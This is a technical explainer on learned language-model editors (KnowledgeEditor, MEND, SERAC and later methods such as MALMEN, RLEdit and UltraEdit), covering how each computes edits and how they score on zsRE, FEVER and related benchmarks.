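# Learned model editors: KnowledgeEditor, MEND and SERAC

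## What is a learned model editor, and how did KnowledgeEditor work?

A learned model editor is a small auxiliary system that changes one fact or behaviour of a language model on request and, ideally, leaves the rest as it was. Its developers train it in advance on many example changes so that it can make new ones quickly. Three early designs are KnowledgeEditor and MEND, both from 2021, and SERAC, from 2022. KnowledgeEditor and MEND compute changes to the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, while SERAC stores the changes in an external memory and leaves the weights as they were.

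Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021), which introduced KnowledgeEditor, gives the example of a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. In a database, someone could change the entry to "Windhoek". A neural network has no such entry, because each fact depends on many weights that also affect many other facts.

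Retraining the model on corrected text takes far too much computation to fix one answer, and a lookup table that overrides the bad answer would miss the same question in other words. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than retraining because it continues ordinary training on only the corrected example. Training software first computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes as each weight changes. Adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, called the fine-tuning gradient, makes the wanted answer more likely. Because the calculation uses only one example, the model can overfit, getting that example right but making its other answers worse.

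Fine-tuning a model to change some facts can severely reduce its accuracy on others. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a single layer of BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million weights, to change 32 facts. The model then got roughly 80% of the changed facts right, but its accuracy on the other facts fell from 50.50% to between 0.37% and 15.09%, depending on the layer.

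An edit is a requested change, specified by an input and usually the new output wanted for it. The base model is the model that receives the edit. The edit scope is the set of inputs whose correct output changes because of the edit. For an edit about Namibia's capital, "Which city is Namibia's capital?" is in scope and a question about Kenya is not. Researchers judge an editor on edit success, generality and locality. Edit success is the share of in-scope test inputs for which the model gives the new answer. Generality is whether the new answer carries over to rephrasings, and locality is whether outputs for unrelated inputs stay the same.

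### Earlier attempts

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, prepared the base model itself for editing. At each step of training the network on its normal task, they also applied a trial correction using a few steps of gradient descent, then penalised the network if the correction failed or changed its other outputs. They measured those changes with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

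On a small image-classification task, editing an ordinary network changed its error rate across the test set by 1.77 percentage points on average, even with the best optimiser tried. Training the network to be editable cut this damage, called drawdown, to 0.86 points and left the network about as accurate as before. But the method requires retraining the model one wants to edit, which is demanding for a large language model. It also changes the model before anyone has asked for an edit. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, the MEND paper, that nothing guarantees the editable version will answer as the original did, and that keeping the two close requires holding a second copy of the base model in memory during training.

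Zhu and colleagues kept ordinary fine-tuning and limited how far it could go. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones and $N$ examples of the changed facts, they solved

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta-\theta_0\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The version that worked best caps the movement of each weight at $\varepsilon$. When only the last layer of BERT-base could change under this cap, the model got 77.84% of the 32 changed facts right and still got 43.40% of the others. The method requires a careful choice of $\varepsilon$ and layer, because a cap that is too tight blocks the edit, one that is too loose makes the model forget other facts again, and the best layer varied with the number of facts. De Cao and colleagues objected more fundamentally that distance between weights is the wrong thing to limit, because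 a neural network is so nonlinear that a tiny movement of its weights can change its outputs completely.

### How KnowledgeEditor computes an edit

KnowledgeEditor requires no special preparation of the base model. A separate network predicts the change. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, used the name hypernetwork for a network that generates the weights of another, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned function from some conditioning signal, such as a task description, to the main network's weights. In KnowledgeEditor the signal is the edit, and the output is a shift that the software adds to the existing weights:

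$$\theta' = \theta + g(x, y, a; \phi).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the old answer, $a$ is the new answer, and $\phi$ denotes the hypernetwork's weights, the only weights that change during the editor's training.

The software first joins $x$, $y$ and $a$ into one text with separators and passes it through a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions. A small feed-forward network condenses the result into a single vector. From that vector, five further small networks produce the ingredients of the change to one weight matrix $W$. If $W$ has $r$ rows and $c$ columns, they output two vectors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of length $r$, two vectors $\gamma$ and $\delta$ of length $c$, and a single number $\eta$. The software also computes $G$, the gradient of the loss for the new answer with respect to $W$, and combines everything:

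$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\,(S \odot G + B),\qquad S = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha)\,\gamma^{\top},\quad B = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta)\,\delta^{\top}.$$

The matrix $S$ has the same shape as $W$ and is rank-one, meaning that each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $S$ scales each component of the gradient, and can reverse its sign because $\gamma$ may be negative. The offset $B$ is also rank-one and adds a separate change. The function $\sigma$ maps $\eta$ to a value between 0 and 1 that scales the whole update, so when this value is near zero, $W$ barely changes.

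The rank-one form saves space. A 768-by-768 matrix, a typical size in BERT-base, has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one matrix of that shape can be specified with two vectors of 768 numbers. A hypernetwork that produced every entry separately would grow with the square of the base model's size, whereas this one grows in proportion to it. It is still about half the size of the base model, with 54 million weights to the base model's 110 million. When De Cao and colleagues left out the gradient, training on their fact-checking task took about ten times as long, and on question answering the editor never became usable.

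To train the editor, they gave it a large set of example edits and solved a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{\hat x\in\mathcal{P}^x}\mathcal{L}(\theta';\hat x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x'\in\mathcal{O}^x}\sum_{c} p(c\mid x',\theta)\,\log\frac{p(c\mid x',\theta)}{p(c\mid x',\theta')}\ \le\ m .$$

The sum on the left is the loss for the new answer over $\mathcal{P}^x$, which contains the edited input and, optionally, paraphrases of it. The editor receives only $x$, because paraphrases won't be available when someone uses it. The sum on the right is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' probabilities for each possible answer $c$, added up over other inputs $\mathcal{O}^x$. The margin $m$ limits how much the edit may change those probabilities. Nothing in the objective requires $a$ to be true, and De Cao and colleagues warned that malicious users could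 insert falsehoods in the same way.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so De Cao and colleagues turned the constraint into a penalty. Its strength adjusts during training, rising while the disturbance exceeds $m$, and they estimated the disturbance from a sample of other inputs at each step. A loose margin permits damage, but starting with a very tight one may leave the editor with no acceptable edit to find. They therefore started with a loose margin and multiplied $m$ by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of edits succeeded on validation data. For fact-checking, $m$ went from 0.1 down to 0.001, which takes about 21 reductions.

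### What the 2021 experiments found

De Cao and colleagues tested the editor on two tasks in which the base model had to answer from its weights, without consulting documents. For fact-checking, they used BERT-base and the dataset introduced in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Its annotators wrote 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, deliberately altering many of them, and labeled each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The editing experiments used only the supported and refuted claims, and an edit flipped the model's verdict on a claim.

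For question answering, De Cao and colleagues used BART-base, a text-generating model with 139 million weights, and the zsRE dataset. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) built zsRE for a different purpose in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, but it suits editing well because crowd workers wrote about ten question templates for each type of fact. For example, "Where did x graduate from?" and "What is x's alma mater?" mean the same thing. Where human paraphrases were missing, De Cao and colleagues made them by translating questions into German and back. For each edit, they chose a new answer that the base model ranked just below its first choice.

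The table gives their results as percentages. "Kept" is the share of predictions on other inputs that the edit left unchanged, and "rephrased" is the share of machine-generated paraphrases to which the edited model gave the new answer.

| Method | FEVER: success | FEVER: kept | FEVER: rephrased | zsRE: success | zsRE: kept | zsRE: rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100.0 | 99.44 | 42.24 | 98.68 | 91.43 | 89.86 |
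| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 86.95 | 95.58 | 100.0 | 67.55 | 97.77 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method, all layers | 100.0 | 94.07 | 83.30 | 80.65 | 95.56 | 76.41 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.80 | 98.14 | 82.69 | 94.65 | 98.73 | 86.50 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 98.50 | 98.55 | 95.25 | 94.12 | 98.56 | 91.20 |
| KnowledgeEditor, weight-distance constraint | 99.10 | 45.10 | 99.01 | 99.10 | 46.66 | 97.16 |

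Fine-tuning could do well on any one measure, but only by doing worse on another. Training only the first layer preserved nearly all other predictions on FEVER, but the edit carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases, so the model had learned a particular sentence rather than the fact. Training all layers solved the paraphrase problem but changed about a third of the unrelated answers on zsRE. KnowledgeEditor was rarely the best on any one measure, but it had no result that bad. Adding paraphrases to its training removed more than 70% of its remaining failures on rephrased claims and about a third of those on rephrased questions, with almost no loss elsewhere. Its success rate fell short of 100% partly because it made only one update per edit, while the fine-tuning methods repeated theirs until the answer changed. When De Cao and colleagues let the basic editor repeat its update too,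 it succeeded on every FEVER edit and 99.23% of zsRE edits.

The bottom row tests their objection to weight distance. They kept the same hypernetwork but constrained the size of the weight change instead of the change in outputs. Edits still succeeded and spread to paraphrases, but only 45.10% of other predictions stayed the same on FEVER and 46.66% on zsRE. Because FEVER has only two possible verdicts, the edited model reversed more than half of its other predictions. This is strong evidence against training a hypernetwork with a weight constraint, which gives it no signal about other inputs. It is weaker evidence against weight limits in general, since Zhu and colleagues' weight-limited method kept about 95% of other predictions on both tasks, though one in five of its edits failed on zsRE.

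The "kept" columns count unchanged predictions, whether right or wrong. The BART model answered only 22.1% of zsRE questions correctly before editing, so an editor that preserves 98% of its outputs is mostly preserving mistakes. That is a fair test of locality, but it gives little evidence about editing a model that is usually right. Both base models were also small for the time, and the method later failed on larger ones.

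De Cao and colleagues also examined which weights the trained editor changed. In BART, the gradients were largest in the first layer of the encoder, the half of the model that processes the question, and in the last layer of the decoder, which writes the answer. The editor's changes were instead concentrated in the attention mechanism's query and key matrices, which control how much each word draws on every other word. It changed the value matrices, which control what information passes between words, much less. The editor's updates had almost no correlation with the raw gradient (a cosine similarity of about −0.02, against 0.45 for fine-tuning), though low similarity is common in a space with so many dimensions. These results don't establish that facts are stored in the query and key weights, because an editor trained to produce a certain change learns to modify whichever weights make that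 change easy, and these need not be the ones that store the fact. De Cao and colleagues left a proper investigation to others.

### Correcting real errors

Most people want an editor to correct a model's mistakes, not to swap an answer for the model's own runner-up. Hase, Diab and colleagues compared the two tasks in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (2023), first released as *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). On zsRE, their own learned editor succeeded 97.41% of the time when the target was an answer the base model already rated likely, and 94.46% of the time when it had to replace a wrong answer with the right one. The failure rate roughly doubled, from 2.59% to 5.54%.

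They also tuned the baseline more carefully, choosing an ordinary optimiser's type, learning rate and number of steps for each dataset. For single corrections on zsRE, plain gradient descent succeeded 99.36% of the time, against 84.73% for KnowledgeEditor, and it preserved slightly more of the other predictions (74.73% against 71.55%). On FEVER, all the methods were close to perfect. So a good part of KnowledgeEditor's apparent lead over fine-tuning in 2021 may have come from weak baselines and easy targets. Unlike an ordinary optimiser, a learned editor also needs a large training set before it can make its first edit.

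Hase and colleagues proposed a new training objective for the same hypernetwork, called SLAG (Sequential, Local and Generalizing). It trains the editor to make several small steps per edit instead of one large one, and it uses correct answers as targets when the base model is wrong. When the dataset includes other facts about the same subject, SLAG also penalises changes to them. For example, changing the answer about which award a chemist won should not alter the answer about where she studied. These related facts were the most likely to change. On a dataset of Wikidata facts, a single SLAG edit preserved 63.51% of predictions overall but only 47.85% of those about the same subject, so a locality test that samples questions at random will miss much of the damage.

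For single corrections on zsRE, SLAG raised KnowledgeEditor's success rate from 84.73% to 94.29% and kept more of the other predictions (80.48%) than plain gradient descent did. The gain was larger for sequential edits, where each edit starts from weights that earlier ones have already changed. KnowledgeEditor wasn't originally trained for this, and after ten zsRE edits in a row, only 0.10% of the edits held and 0.05% of other predictions survived. SLAG trains on whole sequences, and 87.57% of its edits held, compared with 82.71% for gradient descent. On FEVER, however, gradient descent kept 91.86% of other predictions after ten edits, while SLAG kept 70.30%. Even with SLAG, ten corrections on zsRE changed more than half of the model's other answers.

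## How does MEND turn a gradient into an edit, and how many edits can it make?

KnowledgeEditor's hypernetwork takes the text of an edit as input and only rescales the gradient. MEND, short for Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition, takes the gradient as input, which is difficult because gradients are so large. One weight matrix in a large model may have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, so its gradient has 100 million entries. Even a network with no hidden layer would need two trillion weights to map all those entries to just two vectors of 10,000 numbers.

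### Splitting the gradient into two vectors

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* gets around this with a fact about how gradients arise. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For one token, a layer multiplies an input vector $u$ by its weight matrix $W$ to give an output $q = Wu$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $q$, which ordinary training software computes anyway. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through $q_i$, and $q_i=\sum_j W_{ij}u_j$, so the chain rule gives

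$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i}\,\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i u_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L=\delta u^{\top}.$$

The whole gradient is the outer product of two vectors, and 20,000 numbers describe all 100 million entries. Take $u=(2,1)$ and $\delta=(0.5,-1)$:

$$\delta u^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is a multiple of $u$. If an edit has several tokens, its gradient is the sum of one such matrix per token.

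MEND's editor network receives $u$ and $\delta$ and returns altered versions, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The software then changes the weights to $\tilde W=W-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^{\top}$, where $\alpha$ is a step size learned for each layer. For any other input $v$, the layer's output becomes

$$\tilde W v = Wv-\alpha\,(\tilde u\cdot v)\,\tilde\delta .$$

The edit therefore changes the layer's output for $v$ in proportion to the dot product $\tilde u\cdot v$, which measures how much the two vectors overlap. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and the editor leaves $\delta$ unchanged but changes $u$ from $(2,1)$ to $\tilde u=(2,0)$. For the edited input $(2,1)$, the overlap is 4 and the output moves by $(-2,4)$. For an input of $(1,3)$, the overlap is 2 and the output moves half as far. For $(0,3)$, the overlap is zero and the output doesn't change, whereas the raw gradient would have moved it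 by $(-1.5,3)$. A good $\tilde u$ overlaps with the inputs that rephrasings produce and with few other inputs.

### The editor network and its training

The editor joins $u$ and $\delta$ into one vector $z$ and passes it through two small blocks:

$$h=z+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_1\odot(U_1V_1z+b)+o_1\big),\qquad g(z)=h+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_2\odot U_2V_2h+o_2\big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each product $U_jV_j$ replaces one large matrix with two thin ones, so the editor's size grows in proportion to the layer's width rather than its square. Layers whose weight matrices have the same shape share $U_j$ and $V_j$, but each layer has its own scales $s$ and offsets $o$. The output $g(z)$ splits into $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$.

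$U_1$ and $U_2$ start as zeros, so the added terms vanish and the editor initially returns its input unchanged. With this identity start, training begins from something close to ordinary fine-tuning and improves on it. The entries of $u$ and $\delta$ can also differ by several orders of magnitude, so the software first normalises each entry to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the editor's training set. On the harder task, editing distilGPT-2, a text generator with 82 million weights, Mitchell and colleagues measured edit success of 0.86 with the full design, 0.27 without the identity start and 0.02 without normalisation. On zsRE questions, the same omissions lowered edit success by only a few points. A version that used less computation by altering only the smaller of the two vectors still reached 0.80 on distilGPT-2.

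Each training step uses an edit, a rephrasing $x_e'$ with the new answer $a$, and a randomly chosen input $x_{\text{loc}}$ that is probably unrelated. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the edited ones, the editor minimises

$$0.1\,\big[-\log p(a\mid x_e',\theta')\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}},\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}},\theta')\big).$$

The first term rewards generality, and the second rewards locality. The base model's weights stay fixed during training, which takes less than a day on one graphics processor (GPU), even for a model with more than 10 billion weights.

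To make an edit, MEND runs the input through the base model and saves $u$ at every editable layer. It computes the loss for the new answer and backpropagates to get each $\delta$. The editor transforms each token's $u$ and $\delta$. MEND then takes the outer product of each transformed pair, sums the products for each layer, and subtracts the sum from that layer's weights in a single update.

### Results on larger models

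Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on four models that were large for 2021. For GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which generate text, they edited the model to continue a Wikipedia passage with a particular ten tokens, then tested whether the edit generalized by cutting up to half of the passage from its start. For the two T5 models, the edits used zsRE questions. Edit success in the table is the average over the edited input and its variants. The figures in brackets are increases in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

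| Editor | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) | GPT-J (6 billion) | T5-XL (2.8 billion) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 (0.195) | 0.80 (0.125) | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 0.40 (0.026) | 0.36 (0.109) | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 (0.137) | 0.01 (0.068) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 (0.057) | 0.88 (0.031) | 0.88 | 0.89 |

MEND's edit success was much higher than fine-tuning's on GPT-Neo and T5-XL, but only 0.02 higher on T5-XXL. On GPT-J its clearer gain was in locality, as it increased perplexity only a quarter as much as fine-tuning did. Accuracy on the T5 models fell by about 0.001 or less with every editor, but this is weak evidence of locality. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that these models had not finished learning to answer questions. If so, each edit also gave them a little extra training, which could offset any accuracy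 lost to the edit.

KnowledgeEditor almost never succeeded on these models, though in the same study it scored 0.98 on the small BART-base. Mitchell and colleagues offered three hypotheses. First, KnowledgeEditor has to translate text into weight changes, which are very different from text. Second, its hypernetwork does not receive the gradient as input, and the gradient shows which weights matter most for the answer. Third, its mask and offset are rank-one however long the edit is, whereas MEND adds a rank-one change for every token, giving a total rank of 10 or even 100. The third hypothesis fits KnowledgeEditor's score of 0.25 on distilGPT-2, where the new output was ten tokens long. It doesn't explain the failure on T5, where the answers were short and the same kind of edit had worked on BART. No experiment distinguished between these hypotheses.

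All the MEND results above came from editing MLP layers near the end of the model. These layers process each token separately. Editing attention layers instead lowered success from 0.88 to 0.54 on GPT-J and from 0.89 to 0.78 on T5-XXL. This could mean that MLP layers store facts, as some earlier research suggested, or that they contain most of the model's weights and so give the editor more to change.

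### Edits that spread too far

Some edits changed answers that should have stayed the same. Mitchell and colleagues edited a T5 model with 770 million weights to change its answer about which company makes the Astra from "Mahindra" to "Opel". The edited model still gave the right makers for the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it now gave Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, which it had got right before the edit. Another edit, crediting *Thriller* to Michael Jackson, also led the model to credit him with AC/DC's *Back in Black*.

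The overlap rule suggests a reason for this, since questions about car makers probably produce similar inputs inside the model. A $\tilde u$ that covers rephrasings of the Astra question can therefore easily cover the F-150 question too. Training does little to prevent this, because a randomly chosen question is rarely about another car. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that their locality examples were too easy and proposed using harder ones. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the ROME editor, also reported that models edited with MEND often gave the new answer for other subjects.

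### Many edits at once

MEND makes a batch of edits by computing a separate weight change for each edit and adding them up. On BART-base, with an editor trained for each batch size, edit success was 0.98 for one edit, 0.97 for 5, 0.89 for 25, 0.78 for 75 and 0.67 for 125. Accuracy on other questions fell by only 0.012 with 125 edits, so the main problem was interference between edits.

MEND did far worse at 10,000 edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which has no trained editor. For each fact, MEMIT searches for an internal vector that would make the model give the new answer. It then solves for weight changes that produce all these vectors together while changing the layer's response to a sample of ordinary text as little as possible. After 10,000 zsRE edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly with MEMIT,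 69.6% with fine-tuning and 19.4% with MEND, compared with 26.4% before any edits.

That comparison put MEND at a disadvantage because Meng and colleagues used an editor trained for single edits, as Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023) pointed out in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*. MEND was also much faster than MEMIT in a later test on zsRE. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, measured 0.97 seconds per edit for MEND and 6.07 for MEMIT, including preparation.

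Tan and colleagues kept MEND's editor network but replaced the step that adds together the weight changes for separate edits. When added, these changes can interfere with each other. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. One edit should raise the output by 1 for the input $(1,0)$, and another should lower it by 1 for $(1,1)$. Applied alone, the weight changes $(1,0)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$ each make their intended edit. Their sum, $(0.5,-0.5)$, raises the first output by only 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, but the weight change $(1,-2)$ satisfies both edits.

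Their method, MALMEN, looks for that joint solution. If $S_j$ is the change that the editor proposes for token $j$, then $d_j=S_ju_j$ is its intended effect on the output. MALMEN collects the inputs as the columns of a matrix $U$ and the effects as the columns of $D$, and finds the single change $S$ that comes closest to producing them all:

$$\min_S\ \|SU-D\|^2+\lambda\|S\|^2,\qquad S^{*}=DU^{\top}(UU^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

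The $\lambda$ term keeps the change small and ensures a unique solution even when there are few edits. For 512 edits to GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, this method raised success on the edited questions from 52.2% with addition to 99.7%. On GPT-J, MALMEN succeeded on 99.7% of 8,192 edits and 92.8% of their rephrasings. Tan and colleagues made up to 16,384 edits, which took 12.25 hours including the editor's training, compared with 33.75 hours for MEMIT. They also reduced memory use by running the training calculations for the language model and the editor separately, in small batches.

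### Edits one after another

Batch editing requires all the corrections at once, but in practice they arrive over time. MEND and MALMEN learn to edit the original model, so their training becomes less relevant as successive edits change its weights.

Li and colleagues trained their editor, RLEdit, on whole sequences of edits. After each edit, they measured the loss on that edit, on several earlier ones with decreasing weight, and on unrelated inputs. They added a penalty for large changes to the model's weights and updated the editor only at the end of the sequence. They describe this as reinforcement learning, with the weight change as the action and the negative loss as the reward, though the editor learns by ordinary backpropagation through those losses. SLAG had also been trained on sequences, but of only about ten edits.

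After 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 20, RLEdit succeeded on 89.42% of edited questions, MALMEN on 9.87% and MEND on none. Retraining MEND's editor before every new batch still gave 0.00%, so an outdated editor can't fully explain the failure. The accumulated weight changes were probably damaging the model itself. Results also varied by model and task. On FEVER claims with Gemma-2-9B, MALMEN reached 94.56%, almost level with RLEdit.

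RLEdit changes the same set of layers for every edit. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a second network that picks about half of those layers each time, and rewarded it when the partial edit did better than editing all of them would have. They made 8,000 edits one at a time, which is a harder test than editing in batches. On Llama-3-8B, HiEdit barely improved success on zsRE (82.10% against RLEdit's 81.43%), but accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 42.73% to 48.42%. Choosing layers at random gave similar success but only 30% to 34% accuracy on unrelated questions, so the learned choice mainly helped locality.

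Wang and colleagues also showed how much these scores depend on the measure. On CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, HiEdit scored 66.53% for success and RLEdit 66.35% under the usual scoring, which shortens answers so that the old and new ones have equal length. When the model's top prediction had to match across the full answer, HiEdit's score fell to 31.66% and RLEdit's to 27.93%.

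### Is the trained editor necessary?

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes the editor network altogether. For each edit, it normalises the same two vectors, the layer's input and the output gradient. It then solves a least-squares problem much like MALMEN's to find the weight change. Its main novelty is that it keeps updating the means and variances used for normalisation as edits accumulate, whereas MEND fixes them during training.

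In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these editors over 20,000 zsRE edits in batches of 100. They also tested their own method, StableEdit, which refines UltraEdit by making some practice edits first and removing correlations between the entries of the gradient. The scores are percentages, and the times are for Llama-3-8B.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B: edited | Llama-3-8B: unrelated | Mistral-7B: edited | Mistral-7B: unrelated | Seconds per edit |
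|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.76 | 38.93 | 44.46 | 48.08 | – |
| MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.33 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| MALMEN | 3.86 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 1.44 |
| RLEdit | 91.09 | 41.43 | 71.62 | 30.70 | 0.22 |
| UltraEdit | 90.07 | 49.51 | 85.30 | 47.38 | 0.07 |
| StableEdit | 90.61 | 48.23 | 87.39 | 50.26 | 0.10 |

The best learned editor beats UltraEdit by one point on one model's edited questions and loses to it everywhere else in the table. UltraEdit also needs no training examples. This is an advantage because Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMSEdit*, found that the learned editors RLEdit and MALMEN get much worse when training examples are scarce. Gu and colleagues used UltraEdit to make up to 2 million edits to Llama-3-8B, after which the model answered 83.45% of the edited questions correctly, but they tested its general language abilities only up to 20,000 edits.

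Normalisation seems to account for most of this stability. When Gu and colleagues stopped updating the means and variances during editing, average success over three models fell from 84.47% to 1.11%. This may be part of why MEND, which keeps these values fixed, breaks down over long sequences. Removing normalisation entirely left success at 36.15%, almost the same as before any editing. The edits were then too weak to have any effect, so some of the benefit may come from giving the weight changes a sensible size.

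Ma and colleagues propose a fuller explanation. The gradients of different edits share a common component, and subtracting their running mean removes it, leaving what is specific to each edit. The weight changes for unrelated edits are then nearly at right angles, so one edit undoes little of another. Normalisation also limits the size of each change, so the model shifts slowly and the running averages stay accurate, improving with more edits. One result fits this explanation: edits in the second half of a long sequence succeeded more often when the first half had already been applied than when editing started at the midpoint. Their proof assumes that the gradients' true mean and variance drift less and less as editing goes on. Nobody can observe those values directly, but the running estimates did drift less over time on several models.

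## What does SERAC gain by storing edits outside the model?

SERAC stores its edits in an external memory, so they can't interfere with each other in the model's weights as MEND's do. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SERAC, argues that a gradient is a poor guide to which inputs an edit should affect.

The gradient for an edit shows how to change the answer to one question, but different parts of a network may handle different inputs. The weights that matter for "Who is the UK prime minister?" may have little to do with those that matter for "Where is Boris Johnson the prime minister?", even though one edit should update both answers. SERAC therefore works from the text of the edit instead of its gradient, and it uses separate networks to decide when an answer should change and what it should become. The argument about gradients is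 still a hypothesis because the experiments compared whole editors and didn't test it directly.

### How SERAC answers a question

SERAC adds three parts to the base model. The edit memory is a list of edits. The scope classifier is a small language model that takes a stored edit $z_i$ and a new input $x$, and estimates the probability $g(z_i,x)$ that the input is in scope. The counterfactual model is another small language model, which reads an edit and an input together and gives the answer that would be right if the edit were true. With $h$ for the counterfactual model and $f$ for the base model, SERAC's output is

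$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}h(z_{i^*},x)&\text{if } g(z_{i^*},x)\ge 0.5\\ f(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{where } i^*=\arg\max_i\, g(z_i,x).$$

Suppose the memory contains two edits, "What is the capital of Namibia? Windhoek" and "Who is the UK prime minister? Boris Johnson". A user asks, "Where is Boris Johnson the prime minister?" The classifier gives the Namibia edit a score of 0.02 and the Johnson edit 0.94 (all scores here are invented). Since 0.94 is above the threshold of 0.5, the counterfactual model receives the question with the Johnson edit and answers "the UK". The user then asks for the capital of Kenya, and the edits score 0.21 and 0.01. Both scores are below the threshold, so the base model answers exactly as it would have before any edits.

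The faster of two classifier designs turns the edit and the input into separate vectors and computes the score $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.83. The slower design, cross-attention, reads the edit and the input together. It can compare details such as numbers, but it has to process each input once with every stored edit.

Both small models learn from a dataset of example edits, each with in-scope inputs $x_{\text{in}}$, their correct answers $y_{\text{in}}$, and out-of-scope inputs $x_{\text{out}}$. They train separately, each minimising the average of its own loss:

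$$\ell_g=-\log g(z,x_{\text{in}})-\log\big(1-g(z,x_{\text{out}})\big),\qquad \ell_h=-\log p_h(y_{\text{in}}\mid z,x_{\text{in}}).$$

This training doesn't use the base model. The counterfactual model is trained only on in-scope inputs, so the classifier has to keep out-of-scope inputs from reaching it.

### The four tests of 2022

Mitchell and colleagues built three new tests because the existing ones were too easy, and kept the old zsRE test for comparison.

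- **QA** is the zsRE test, with rephrased questions in scope and random questions out of scope. The base model was a T5 with 770 million weights.
- **QA-hard** uses the same edits but adds implied questions, such as the one about where Johnson is prime minister, and true/false questions. Its out-of-scope questions are near misses. If an edit changes the class of the ship USS Lawrence, for example, a near miss asks about the class of USS Sumner.
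- **Fact-checking** uses VitaminC, a dataset made from Wikipedia revisions in early 2020. The edit is a sentence of new evidence, such as a report of 50 coronavirus cases in Idaho by March 23. A claim that Idaho had fewer than 70 cases before March 24 is in scope. The hard out-of-scope claims are on a related subject, but the evidence doesn't settle them. The base model was BERT-base.
- **ConvSent** tests opinions in conversation. The edit is an instruction, such as "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative", with no example answer. The base model was BlenderBot, a chatbot with 90 million weights.

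For the first three tests, edit success has its usual meaning, and drawdown is the share of out-of-scope answers that change. ConvSent has no single right answer, so Mitchell and colleagues compared the probabilities that the edited model gave to sample replies:

$$\text{edit success}=\sigma(l^{+}-l^{-})\cdot\min\big(1,\,e^{\,l^{+}-l^{+}_{\text{base}}}\big).$$

Here $l^{+}$ and $l^{-}$ are the average log-probabilities per token of replies with the wanted and unwanted sentiment, and $l^{+}_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's value of $l^{+}$. The $\sigma$ factor rewards the right sentiment, and the other factor penalises drifting off topic. Drawdown for ConvSent is the KL divergence on other topics.

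The table shows edit success, with drawdown in brackets, after 10 simultaneous edits (5 for ConvSent). "Lookup" stores the base model's internal vector for each edited input and returns the stored answer when a new input's vector is close enough to a stored one. "Retrieve and prompt" uses SERAC's classifier to find an edit, then puts that edit in the base model's prompt.

| Test | MEND | Lookup | Retrieve and prompt | SERAC |
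|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 0.823 (0.187) | 0.944 (0.051) | 0.487 (0.030) | 0.986 (0.009) |
| QA-hard | 0.478 (0.255) | 0.515 (0.132) | 0.278 (0.027) | 0.913 (0.028) |
| Fact-checking | 0.598 (0.021) | 0.565 (0.010) | 0.627 (0.010) | 0.877 (0.051) |
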